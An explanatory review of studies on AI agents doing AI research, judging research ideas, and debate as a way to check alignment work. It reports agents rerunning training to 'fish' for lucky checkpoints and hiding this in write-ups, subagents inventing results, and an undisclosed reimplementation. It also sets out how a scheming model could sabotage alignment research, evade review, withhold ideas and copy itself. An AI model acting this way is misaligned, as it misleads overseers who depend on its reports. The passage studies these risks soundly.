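Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. They describe five recurring failures, of which the most damaging was probably poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable result needs. Both agents tested ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and dropped them when the results were weak. If an experiment detects a real effect only 30% of the time, an agent that gives up after one failure will discard 70% of its good ideas. Each agent also started with its most ambitious idea and, after dropping ideas this way, was left with its least interesting one. Claude Fable 5 made much the same mistake when Kirgis and colleagues asked it to improve the setup after some pilot runs, rewriting large parts of the setup based on a single run.

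After dropping their first ideas, the agents rarely found a creative way around a problem, such as a stronger test of the same hypothesis or a different framing of the question. Africa wrote in a progress report that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

The agents also did not backtrack far. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it used these failures to write a paper arguing that what it had attempted could not be done, instead of looking for a seventh approach. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and included no way to report having nothing worth publishing.

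They also managed their resources badly. Both finished with more than half of their API credits unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before a deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how long work takes, and don't account for their own ability to revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours.

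The fifth failure was that the agents lost track of their instructions. Each had one paid credit for the strongest outside reviewing tool, but only one agent used it. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

### A second model, and the limits of two cases

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, because a different framework might have avoided some of these problems. Whenever the agent stopped early, another copy of the model reviewed the PDF and the agent had to continue. The first agent had underspent, but this one used up the $3,000 budget in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left when it started writing the paper. It found a dataset with real shifts, which the first agent had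 mostly lacked, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports similar trouble with older models. Three of its four attempts at autonomous research failed, and the causes it lists also include weak experimental design and lost context.

Two questions are very few, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves, which could make them prefer their own approach. Africa complained in a side comment that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which a blind reviewer could not have done. He said he would leave that comment out of a review. But most of the criticisms don't depend on who wrote the papers. A reader can check for a circular measure or a hand-picked dataset without having written a rival paper.

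The team's views are another possible source of bias. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and one core team member co-wrote the TabPFN paper. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and released most of the material. The collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or could no longer revise a belief they had adopted.

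A bug in OpenClaw also forced the first two agents to restart, 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the other, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this made little difference because the run with more restarts was no worse. That is weak evidence, since both runs had restarts. The Codex run is stronger evidence because it reproduced most of the failures in a different framework.

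The study shows that the agents fell well short of a good conference paper while leaving much of their budget unused. It doesn't show that a person would have done better in six days, because the original researchers worked for months and used far more GPU time. Models have also improved since then. Kirgis and colleagues cite a board game at which models had failed to improve over 30 attempts, but Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models improve substantially within ten.

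### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a task from the research group Epoch AI that has a score but still requires invention. An agent must invent a new method of post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model after it has learned to predict text, and the method must beat a strong existing baseline. The comparison is self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent human paper in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

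On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But it made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the method, the figure was 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, but this may understate what the underlying model can do, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues had left Fable 5 out of their own study for that reason.

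To get these figures, Epoch's researchers had to go through each submission and work out how much of the improvement came from the proposed method, which the score alone could not show. Both agents had inflated their results. Both write-ups described in detail mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

### How a lucky run passes for a discovery

The inflation came mostly from both agents rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the best result, because scores vary slightly between runs of the same recipe. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them in its write-up only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol left them out of its own.

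Suppose the baseline scores 60% on average, and chance moves each run up or down with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1 point. An agent adds a change that does nothing, so its runs have exactly the same distribution. If it makes $n$ independent runs and reports the highest, the expected score is

$$60 + \sigma e_n, \qquad e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. The factor $\Phi(x)^{n-1}$ is the chance that all the other runs fall below $x$. For two runs $e_n$ is 0.56, and it keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

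The useless change has an $n/(n+1)$ chance of beating a single run of the baseline, because each of the $n+1$ runs is equally likely to be the highest and $n$ of them are the agent's.

| Runs of the useless method | Expected apparent gain | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |

If the human method gained 5 points, the best of ten runs would appear to achieve 31% of that gain. Choosing among several checkpoints within each run raises the figure further, but by less than the same number of new runs would, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other.

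The winning checkpoint may be a slightly better model than the others, and testing it again could well confirm this, but the method did not make it better. To test whether a method helps, researchers have to train from scratch several times and average all the results. With ten runs, the average has a standard error of 0.32 points and no upward bias. The nanoGPT contest's eight-run rule served this purpose. Giving the baseline ten attempts as well is fairer than giving it one, but it still favours methods whose results vary more. If the useless change doubled the spread between runs to 2 points, its best of ten would beat the baseline's best of ten by about 1.5 points on average.

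An agent can make this mistake without intending to mislead. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, an AI agent repeatedly edits the training code for a small model and keeps the edits that appear to help. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) lists changes of random seed among the improvements the agent found. A new seed does not improve the training method, so its apparent benefit is luck.

### Correct criticism that went unused

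If only a lack of verification held these agents back, they should have improved once they received accurate criticism. The shadow evaluations come close to testing this, because many of the faults that the human graders raised had already appeared in AI reviews the agents requested.

| Human grader's criticism | The agent's own AI review |
|---|---|
| The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and "the friendliest possible case" |
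| Counting typical words may be circular | A fixed word list may be picking up the topic instead of verbosity |
| A few failed signals don't show that none exists | Six hand-designed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| The alarm repeats published methods | The methods are off-the-shelf and largely confirm what people already thought |

Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. By the end, the reviewer was complaining about a 40-line hedged passage in the personality paper in which the agents argued with imaginary reviewers.

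Criticism did sometimes lead to real work. After scoring 3 out of 10 in its first review, the personality agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It also compared its method with a rival given the same training budget, and dropped its headline claim when the rival performed equally well. On the extra day it tried one new method, which failed. The TabPFN agent noticed that its main finding appeared to reverse, checked the statistics and traced the reversal to an error. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, although most of the people they surveyed had expected selective reporting. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. The agents could therefore check facts and act on what they found, but they were much worse at acting on the criticism that the whole project was too weak.

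Part of this is still a failure of verification. The AI reviews listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The reviews mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, which may have suggested to the agents that a few more revisions would be enough. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which also used that tool, concludes that it "cannot be trusted in isolation".

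We also don't know whether the stricter reviewers can recognise good work, because all the papers they saw were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. The study suggests that their false positive rate is low but doesn't estimate their true positive rate. If both rates were zero, a model trained on their accept-or-reject verdicts would learn nothing. Kirgis and colleagues raise the possibility of using such reviews as a reward and acknowledge that they can't establish the reviewers' accuracy. Sending the two human papers through the same reviewers would be an inexpensive start.

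### Knowing the method and still falling short

InnovationEval comes closer to separating ideas from execution. After designing the task but before writing it up, Epoch also tested two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra reimplemented part of SDPO without saying so and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 did not match the published result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

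These models had a good idea and a score to check it against, so a lack of either can't explain why they fell short. They came closer than the models that had to invent something, which suggests that finding a good idea was part of the difficulty for Sol and Fable 5. The rest of the difficulty seems to be execution. Trehan and Chopra describe a clear case where a coding agent hit a time limit with 1% of the training done. The agent then replaced the planned design, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard one that it described as far more efficient.

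However, execution and verification are hard to separate here. When Fable 5.1's version of SDPO did badly, Duhem's problem arose again, because the score could not show whether the idea was wrong, the code had a bug or the settings were poor. Fable 5.1 had unusually strong reason to blame its own code, since a published paper had reported that the method works, but it dropped the method anyway. The TabPFN agent made a similar mistake when it treated six failures as proof that nothing could succeed. In both cases the measurements may well have been accurate, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from them.

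The two studies contradict the strictest form of the bottleneck claim, that better checking is all these agents need. A weaker form might still be true. Agents could learn to respond to criticism and diagnose failed experiments if training rewarded them for it, but that would require a verifier that can tell a good response from one that only adds another caveat. Newer models have not clearly overcome these problems. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that in November, none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work.

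A better way to separate the explanations than either study used would be to give an agent the human graders' reviews after its first submission, with the faults ranked by importance, and another six days. If the second paper were much better, the AI reviews would have been the weak point. If the agent added more caveats, the problem would be how it responds to criticism, and a more accurate reviewer would not help much.

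## Models that judge research ideas before the work is done

The agents in the shadow evaluations spent days and thousands of dollars on ideas that experts later found weak. A reliable judge of ideas could have stopped that work at the start. It would be more useful still in a laboratory, where every test takes time and materials. Its ratings could also serve as the reward for training a model to propose better ideas.

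Researchers call this skill research taste, meaning the ability to judge, before anyone knows the results, which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Building a verifier for it requires deciding what counts as a correct verdict. Some studies define the better idea as the one experts prefer, others as the one researchers go on to cite, and others as the one that works better when tried. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

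### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 human-written proposals for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated those proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions with three proposals each remained.

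Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, then revised their scores and stated their confidence. Baig and colleagues then checked how often each researcher's preferences matched those of the pair they had not spoken to.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
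|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would produce 50%, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Only the judgements that researchers felt strongly about after talking were clearly better than chance. One likely reason is that conversation corrects simple mistakes. In 17% of the disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about earlier work. Averaging the two partners' original scores did not raise agreement, which suggests that the discussions added information. But 23% of the disagreements were about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave, and 21% were about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility. Pairs had about 12 minutes per question, which is unlikely to be enough to settle these disagreements.

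The benchmark keeps only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears more than ten times. This leaves 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agree with the labels on an estimated 77% of them.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, at 60%, and the worst scored 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5 is only narrowly distinguishable from a coin toss and the order of the other models means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released the month after Fable 5, did no better, at 51% and 48%.

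Some of the failure comes from models judging proposals by how well they answer their question, which the instructions told them not to focus on. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. The models' explanations suggest that this criterion drove 42% of their verdicts on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points.

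The models also weighed importance and novelty differently from the researchers. They were asked separately which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel, and they generally preferred the one they had rated more important. Those importance ratings hardly predicted the researchers' preferences. The novelty ratings predicted them much better, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, but the models gave novelty almost no weight in their own verdicts. They seem to have had some of the information needed to predict the researchers' preferences but not to have used it.

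### How solid is the gap between 60% and 77%?

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so *TASTE* to a large extent tests how well a model predicts one person's taste. Four proposals appear ten times each. Removing them leaves 52 pairs, on which human agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. That gap is less than half the gap on the full set, but 52 pairs are too few to measure it well.

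Critics also objected that the study compared single models with pairs of people, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds but the models could not. They also argued that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and the models reasoned fairly briefly and did not search the literature. Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting, was the only model that improved with more reasoning in both test formats.

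A small trial shows how much expert opinion can vary. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an AI system and entered their two favorites anonymously in the fellowship's real selection round. The selectors did not notice that an AI had written the proposals. They ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

### When reviewers agree and are wrong

Nobody has carried out the proposals in *TASTE*, so its labels record researchers' preferences rather than results. Two researchers may prefer the same proposal because it is better, or because they trained in the same places and share the same assumptions. LMCA, a set of conceptual arguments rated by experts, has the same limitation because it covers questions without available ground truth.

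Conferences provide a human baseline for judging finished papers. NeurIPS has twice tested its own reviewing, in 2014 and 2021, by sending a sample of submissions to two separate committees. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, give the agreement on decisions in 2021 as 75.8%. (Jiaxin Wen later led the weak-to-strong study as well.)

That sounds respectable, but most submissions are rejections, which makes agreement easy. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees that chose at random would agree on

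$$0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 62.5\%$$

of them. With 75.8% agreement, the committees disagree on 24.2% of papers. Half of those, 12.1%, are papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. That is 48% of everything the first committee accepted, so about half of the accepted papers would have failed with different reviewers.

Wen and colleagues also tested experts on 45 pairs of ideas in natural language processing. For each pair, they asked five researchers who knew the topic which idea had performed better in published experiments. Individual answers matched the majority answer 75.1% of the time, but the majority was right on only 48.9% of the pairs.

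Wen and colleagues compare that 75.1% with the NeurIPS figure, but the 75.1% overstates how much the experts agreed, because each person's vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, so these experts agreed only slightly more than chance. Their agreement also doesn't show which idea worked.

### Counting citations

Citations are cheaper than expert votes and reflect the views of far more people. Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *TastyBench*, counted how many citations a paper had after $t$ months, $C(t)$, and fitted a straight line over its first 15 months:

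$$C(t) = a + bt$$

The study measured a paper's value by the slope $b$, its number of new citations per month. It took 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, programming or reasoning. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Another model then compared the ideas in pairs to produce a ranking, which the study checked against the ranking by $b$.

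Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when prompted to predict citations. Longer summaries of the methods helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often reveal how well the idea worked.

These models are now old, and nobody tested people on the same task. The task was also harder than choosing ideas in practice, because every paper had at least 20 citations. The models had to rank moderate successes against large ones and never had to recognise a failure.

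Models can also train on citations. *AI can learn scientific taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them as its measure of taste and argues that models can acquire it. A model can practise by guessing which of two papers of similar age and topic gathered more citations, since the answer is already on record. This gives it far more data than expert labelling would, because citation databases cover millions of papers, while ten researchers took months to label the proposals in *TASTE*. Once trained, the model can score another model's new ideas.

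A model rewarded for predicted citations would learn to propose whatever attracts citations, and good research is only part of what does. Mahajan and colleagues warn that their measure may reflect authors' prestige or access to computing power. A paper can also be cited because it is wrong in an interesting way, as critics cited the A-Lab paper. And early citations don't reward ideas like neural networks, which most researchers ignored for years before they worked.

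Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, instead measure the community's response by what researchers later publish. They gave models the literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, and compared these with work published in those areas in 2026. The models' proposals fell well short of the human work in both the ideas and the literature they drew on. This method avoids some of the effects of fame, but it rewards predicting what researchers will do, so a good proposal that nobody happened to pursue would score badly.

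Choosing a question may be harder for models than deciding how to study it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark covered in a later section, tests only how models design and interpret experiments on a problem someone else has chosen.

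### Predicting which idea works

A model can learn to judge research ideas from real outcomes, because benchmark results show which of two methods did better. Wen and colleagues collected pairs of methods from AI conference papers. The methods in each pair had the same goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and came from the same paper's experiments, which avoids comparing results from different set-ups. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and human annotators checked the test pairs against the original papers.

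The system first searches for related papers and summarises them. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on the training pairs then predicts which idea in a pair will win. Every test pair included at least one idea from after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search could not return papers from after that date, so the system could not look up the answer.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 52% to 77%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 45% to 54% on the same data, which suggests that the pairs don't contain a simple giveaway. On the 45 pairs that the experts judged, the system got 29 right (64.4%) and the experts got 22. The margin of error on the system's score is about 14 points either way.

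Wen and colleagues showed models each pair of ideas in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% shows some ability, along with a lot of inconsistency. The paper nonetheless describes untrained models as no better than guessing.

The hardest test used unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half from an AI agent and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one. The system correctly picked the winner between the new idea and an existing baseline in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would score at least that well about 8% of the time. The result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the baseline won, because if it usually did, always picking the baseline could score well above 50%.

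Even a judge this weak could help choose which ideas to test. If a laboratory can test only one idea from each of 100 pairs, a judge that is right 64% of the time will pick the better idea in about 64 pairs, compared with about 50 when choosing at random.

Using the judge as a reward is riskier. If it accepts the better idea of a pair with probability $q$ and the worse one with probability $1-q$, the gap between its true and false positive rates is

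$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

which is 0.54 for a judge that is right 77% of the time and 0.2 for one that is right 60% of the time. Models have learned from rewards with a gap of 0.2 when the errors were random. A judge of ideas makes systematic errors, however. Wen and colleagues had a model suggest hundreds of superficial features that might influence the system, and tested 289 of them. When the more specialised idea had won, the system was right about 81% of the time, but when the less specialised one had won, this fell to 62%. A generator trained on its verdicts could raise its score by making its ideas sound more specialised.

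People would also struggle to notice this happening, because the system gives no reasons. Wen and colleagues tried training it to write out its reasoning before the verdict, and accuracy fell back to 48%. They suspect the reasoning available for training was too poor to learn from, since it came from a model whose own accuracy was close to chance.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach with much smaller models (eight billion parameters) and gets its pairs from public leaderboards. Like conference papers, leaderboards mostly record methods that somebody thought worth publishing. Training on them therefore gives a judge few examples of ideas that failed too badly for anyone to write up, though avoiding those would save the most work.

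### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Earlier studies had found that reviewers judged AI-generated research ideas more novel than those of human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether AI-generated ideas kept this advantage after researchers carried them out. Each of 43 expert researchers carried out a randomly assigned idea from either an expert or an AI system. Reviewers then scored the completed work on the same criteria as the original proposals.

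*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the average changes, on a ten-point scale:

| Criterion | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower, at 4.13 against 4.78. This final difference is too small to show that the human ideas were better, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every criterion.

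Si and colleagues checked whether the researchers had spoiled the AI ideas by changing them, and ruled this out as the explanation. Part of the reason seems to be that reviewers have to guess how well a proposal will work, but can see the results of a finished project and hold it to a stricter standard.

Selection may also have contributed. The AI system had generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and put them through a tournament to find the best. Picking the top-rated items from a large set favours those whose ratings are too high. If $R$ is an idea's rating, $Q$ its true quality and $\mu$ the average of both, then in a simple model with normally distributed errors

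$$E[Q \mid R] = \mu + \rho\,(R - \mu), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If half of the variation in ratings is error, $\rho$ is 0.5, and ideas rated two points above average will turn out, on average, to be only one point above it. An AI judged the tournament and people gave the later ratings, so this effect would explain the fall only if both favored the same superficial qualities. The human experts had not chosen their ideas from thousands of candidates, so their scores were likely to fall less.

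The average score for human ideas stayed stable, but reviewers may still have misjudged individual ideas, since overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. The final scores were also opinions, although better-informed ones. The AI ideas came from models that are now several generations old, so the drop may be larger or smaller for current models. The study's more lasting finding is that experts can misjudge one source of ideas much more than another. A model trained to imitate their ratings of proposals would learn the same bias and reward a generator for ideas that look better than they are.

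### Grading a plan against a rubric

A research plan is more detailed than an idea, so a grader can check it point by point. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses published papers to train a model to write such plans. A model extracts from each paper its research goal and a rubric listing what a good plan for that goal should include. The model being trained is given the goal and writes a plan. A copy of the original model, which stays unchanged during training, grades the plan against the rubric, and the grade is the reward.

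The rubric serves as an answer key. The grader is no more capable than the writer was before training, but it has a list of requirements drawn from a paper the writer has not seen. Nobody has to run an experiment or label a plan by hand. Machine-learning experts usually preferred the plans written after training to those written before it.

The writer's instructions rule out some easy ways of impressing a grader. The writer may not praise its own plan or claim results from experiments that nobody has run, and it must explain what each step is, how it will be done, and why.

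A plan can satisfy a rubric and still be wrong. A rubric for making a new crystal and confirming its structure might require a choice of ingredients, a heating schedule, an X-ray measurement, a computed fit to the X-ray pattern and a threshold for success. The A-Lab's 2023 procedure would have met all five requirements and still mistaken known disordered materials for new ones. The rubric also needed to require a way to tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one, but only someone who already knew about the problem would have thought to include that.

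Scoring a plan by the share of rubric items it meets can also favour the wrong plan. On a ten-item rubric, a plan that misses only the decisive control experiment scores 90%, while one that includes it but leaves out two minor details scores 80%. Training would favour the first plan, even though its results would be worthless. Giving the decisive item more weight would help if the model that wrote the rubric could identify it.

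Because the rubric comes from one paper, it also reflects how those researchers approached the problem, and a better plan that takes another route may lose points. Long training adds the over-optimisation problem described earlier for reward models, where the score keeps rising after true quality has peaked. A frozen grader is especially vulnerable because it is not updated to recognise new patterns in the plans as the model writing them changes. Expert comparisons can reveal some of the damage, but they make expert preference the standard again, and the experts, like the grader, are judging plans that nobody has carried out.

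### Finding the errors in a finished paper

*The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI finds only 21% of the errors in manuscripts, even though judging a finished paper should be easier than judging a proposed idea because the results can be inspected. The figure shows how little protection a weak checker provides, though it appears to come from 2025 models and current ones probably do better.

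Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers contain one serious error each. A checker that finds 21% of the errors catches 63 flawed papers and misses 237. Even if it raises no false alarms, 25% of the papers that pass are still flawed, compared with 30% before the check. If it also wrongly flags a tenth of the 700 sound papers, 70 of its 133 warnings are false, and an editor who follows up every warning will spend more than half of that work on sound papers.

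More recent evidence is mixed. The AI reviews in the shadow evaluations raised several of the experts' main criticisms but buried them among minor ones. Errors may also become harder to find as the models that write papers improve.

*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes giving each claim a status based on how thoroughly it has been checked, and using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which claims to check first. A prediction market could collect forecasts from many people and models at little cost. But traders are paid according to which claims turn out to be true, so the market works only if somebody eventually checks enough claims to settle the bets.

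## Debate and error-spotting when the judge cannot check the whole claim

A prediction market for research claims works only if someone can eventually settle the bets, which isn't possible for some claims. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) examines this problem for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith expects that AI will have to do much of this research, because human researchers are slow and scarce and AI may soon speed up the development of more powerful AI. Relying on AI in this way depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad.

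### Evaluating the work and evaluating its source

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation from process-focused evaluation. A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims (output-focused) or ask who wrote it and how it was reviewed (process-focused). Most judgements mix the two. For example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were much cleverer, the same alibi would be weaker evidence.

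How far people can rely on the output alone depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds:

- "Number-go-up" research improves a fixed measure, such as a model's error in predicting text.
- Normal science has no single number, but experiments and mathematics keep correcting it.
- Conceptual research has neither, so people can only think about it and argue.

He puts a lot of alignment research in the second group. For example, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in other ways. Others can test that claim. Such experiments run at computer speed, and researchers can inspect and alter any part of the model, which biologists can't do with a brain. The conceptual group includes defining agency, working out how an AI system might become dangerous, and arguing that a particular system is safe. People have a poor record of settling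 such questions, as philosophy shows.

Carlsmith has several reasons for optimism. The AI researchers only have to match top human experts, and checking work at that level is easier than checking superhuman work. Companies that want AI to do biology or improve AI itself face similar evaluation problems and have money to spend on them. Some AI agents have also begun to do the experimental part of alignment research on problems with a score. Agents that can do this part could test ways of checking the conceptual part. They could take a question with a known answer, hide the answer from a judge, and see which methods lead the judge to it.

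The comparison with other fields has limits. A company can try again after a flawed idea ruins a training run, but a flaw in the argument that a powerful system is safe may cause irreversible damage.

A model that wants to mislead its developers, which Carlsmith calls a schemer, makes all of this harder. It could do honest work in biology and sabotage alignment research, so its success in one field would be weaker evidence about its work in another. It would choose its errors to escape review, so a review that catches honest mistakes might miss them. It could withhold its best ideas, and inspecting the work it submitted would not reveal this. It could also use its access to do other harm, such as copying itself elsewhere. If it can also fake good behaviour in tests, process-focused evaluation fails and, as Carlsmith points out, output-focused evaluation has to compensate. He thought it quite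 unlikely that the models of early 2025 were scheming.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, argue that automating alignment research could fail even if the AI isn't scheming. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. More approval from the same reviewers won't fix that, so Bowkis and colleagues look to methods, such as debate, that let a weak judge evaluate work beyond its own ability.

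### How a debate narrows a claim

In the version of debate that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI model defends a claim and another attacks it. The attacker picks the part it thinks is wrong, and the defender explains that part in more detail. They continue until the dispute is small enough for a judge to settle, and training rewards the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The attacker says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the calculation, the attacker disputes a single call to a software library, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The attacker replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

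An arithmetic example shows why this can work. Suppose a laboratory's measurements are 3, 7, 5, 9, 4, 8, 6 and 6. They add up to 48, but the defender claims they add up to 50.

| Round | Defender's breakdown | Part the attacker disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First four 24, last four 26 | Last four |
| 2 | Fifth and sixth 12, last two 14 | Last two |
| 3 | Seventh 6, eighth 8 | Eighth |

The judge looks up the eighth measurement, finds a 6, and rules against the defender. If a total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong, so the attacker can always pick a wrong part. If the defender had been honest, every part would have been right and the attacker would have lost. With a list of 1,024 measurements, the debate would take only ten rounds, and the judge would still look up just one measurement.

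### When neither side can find the flaw

The attacker won because it could add up each half and see which was wrong. Sometimes an attacker knows a claim is false but can't find the error. Suppose the defender claims that an enormous number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both models can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

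The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. If exactly one does, the attacker knows that one of the ten claims is false but can only guess which. If the defender then splits the range the attacker chose into ten, and does so once more, the attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing right all three times, so the defender nearly always wins with a false claim. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose by itself in earlier experiments with debate.

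In their prover-estimator debate, the attacker no longer has to find the flaw. The defender, now called the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, but the opponent, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. The prover then chooses a part to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability $\hat p$ is too low ($a=1$), too high ($a=-1$) or about right ($a=0$). If they have reached the last round, the judge decides whether that part is true ($z=1$) or false ($z=0$), and the prover earns

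$$a\,(z - \hat p)$$

The estimator gives the claim about each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one of these claims at random and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so its average gain is zero. Obfuscation no longer helps the prover, because the prover can't find the flaw either.

The estimator's probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Given that the number isn't prime, it assigns the whole claim a 0% chance. But ten independent claims with a 90% chance each would all be true 35% of the time, and the rules let the prover profit from that inconsistency. The estimator avoids this by assigning a 100% chance that exactly one of the ten is false, which requires it to give probabilities for combinations of claims as well as for each one.

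### What the proof assumes

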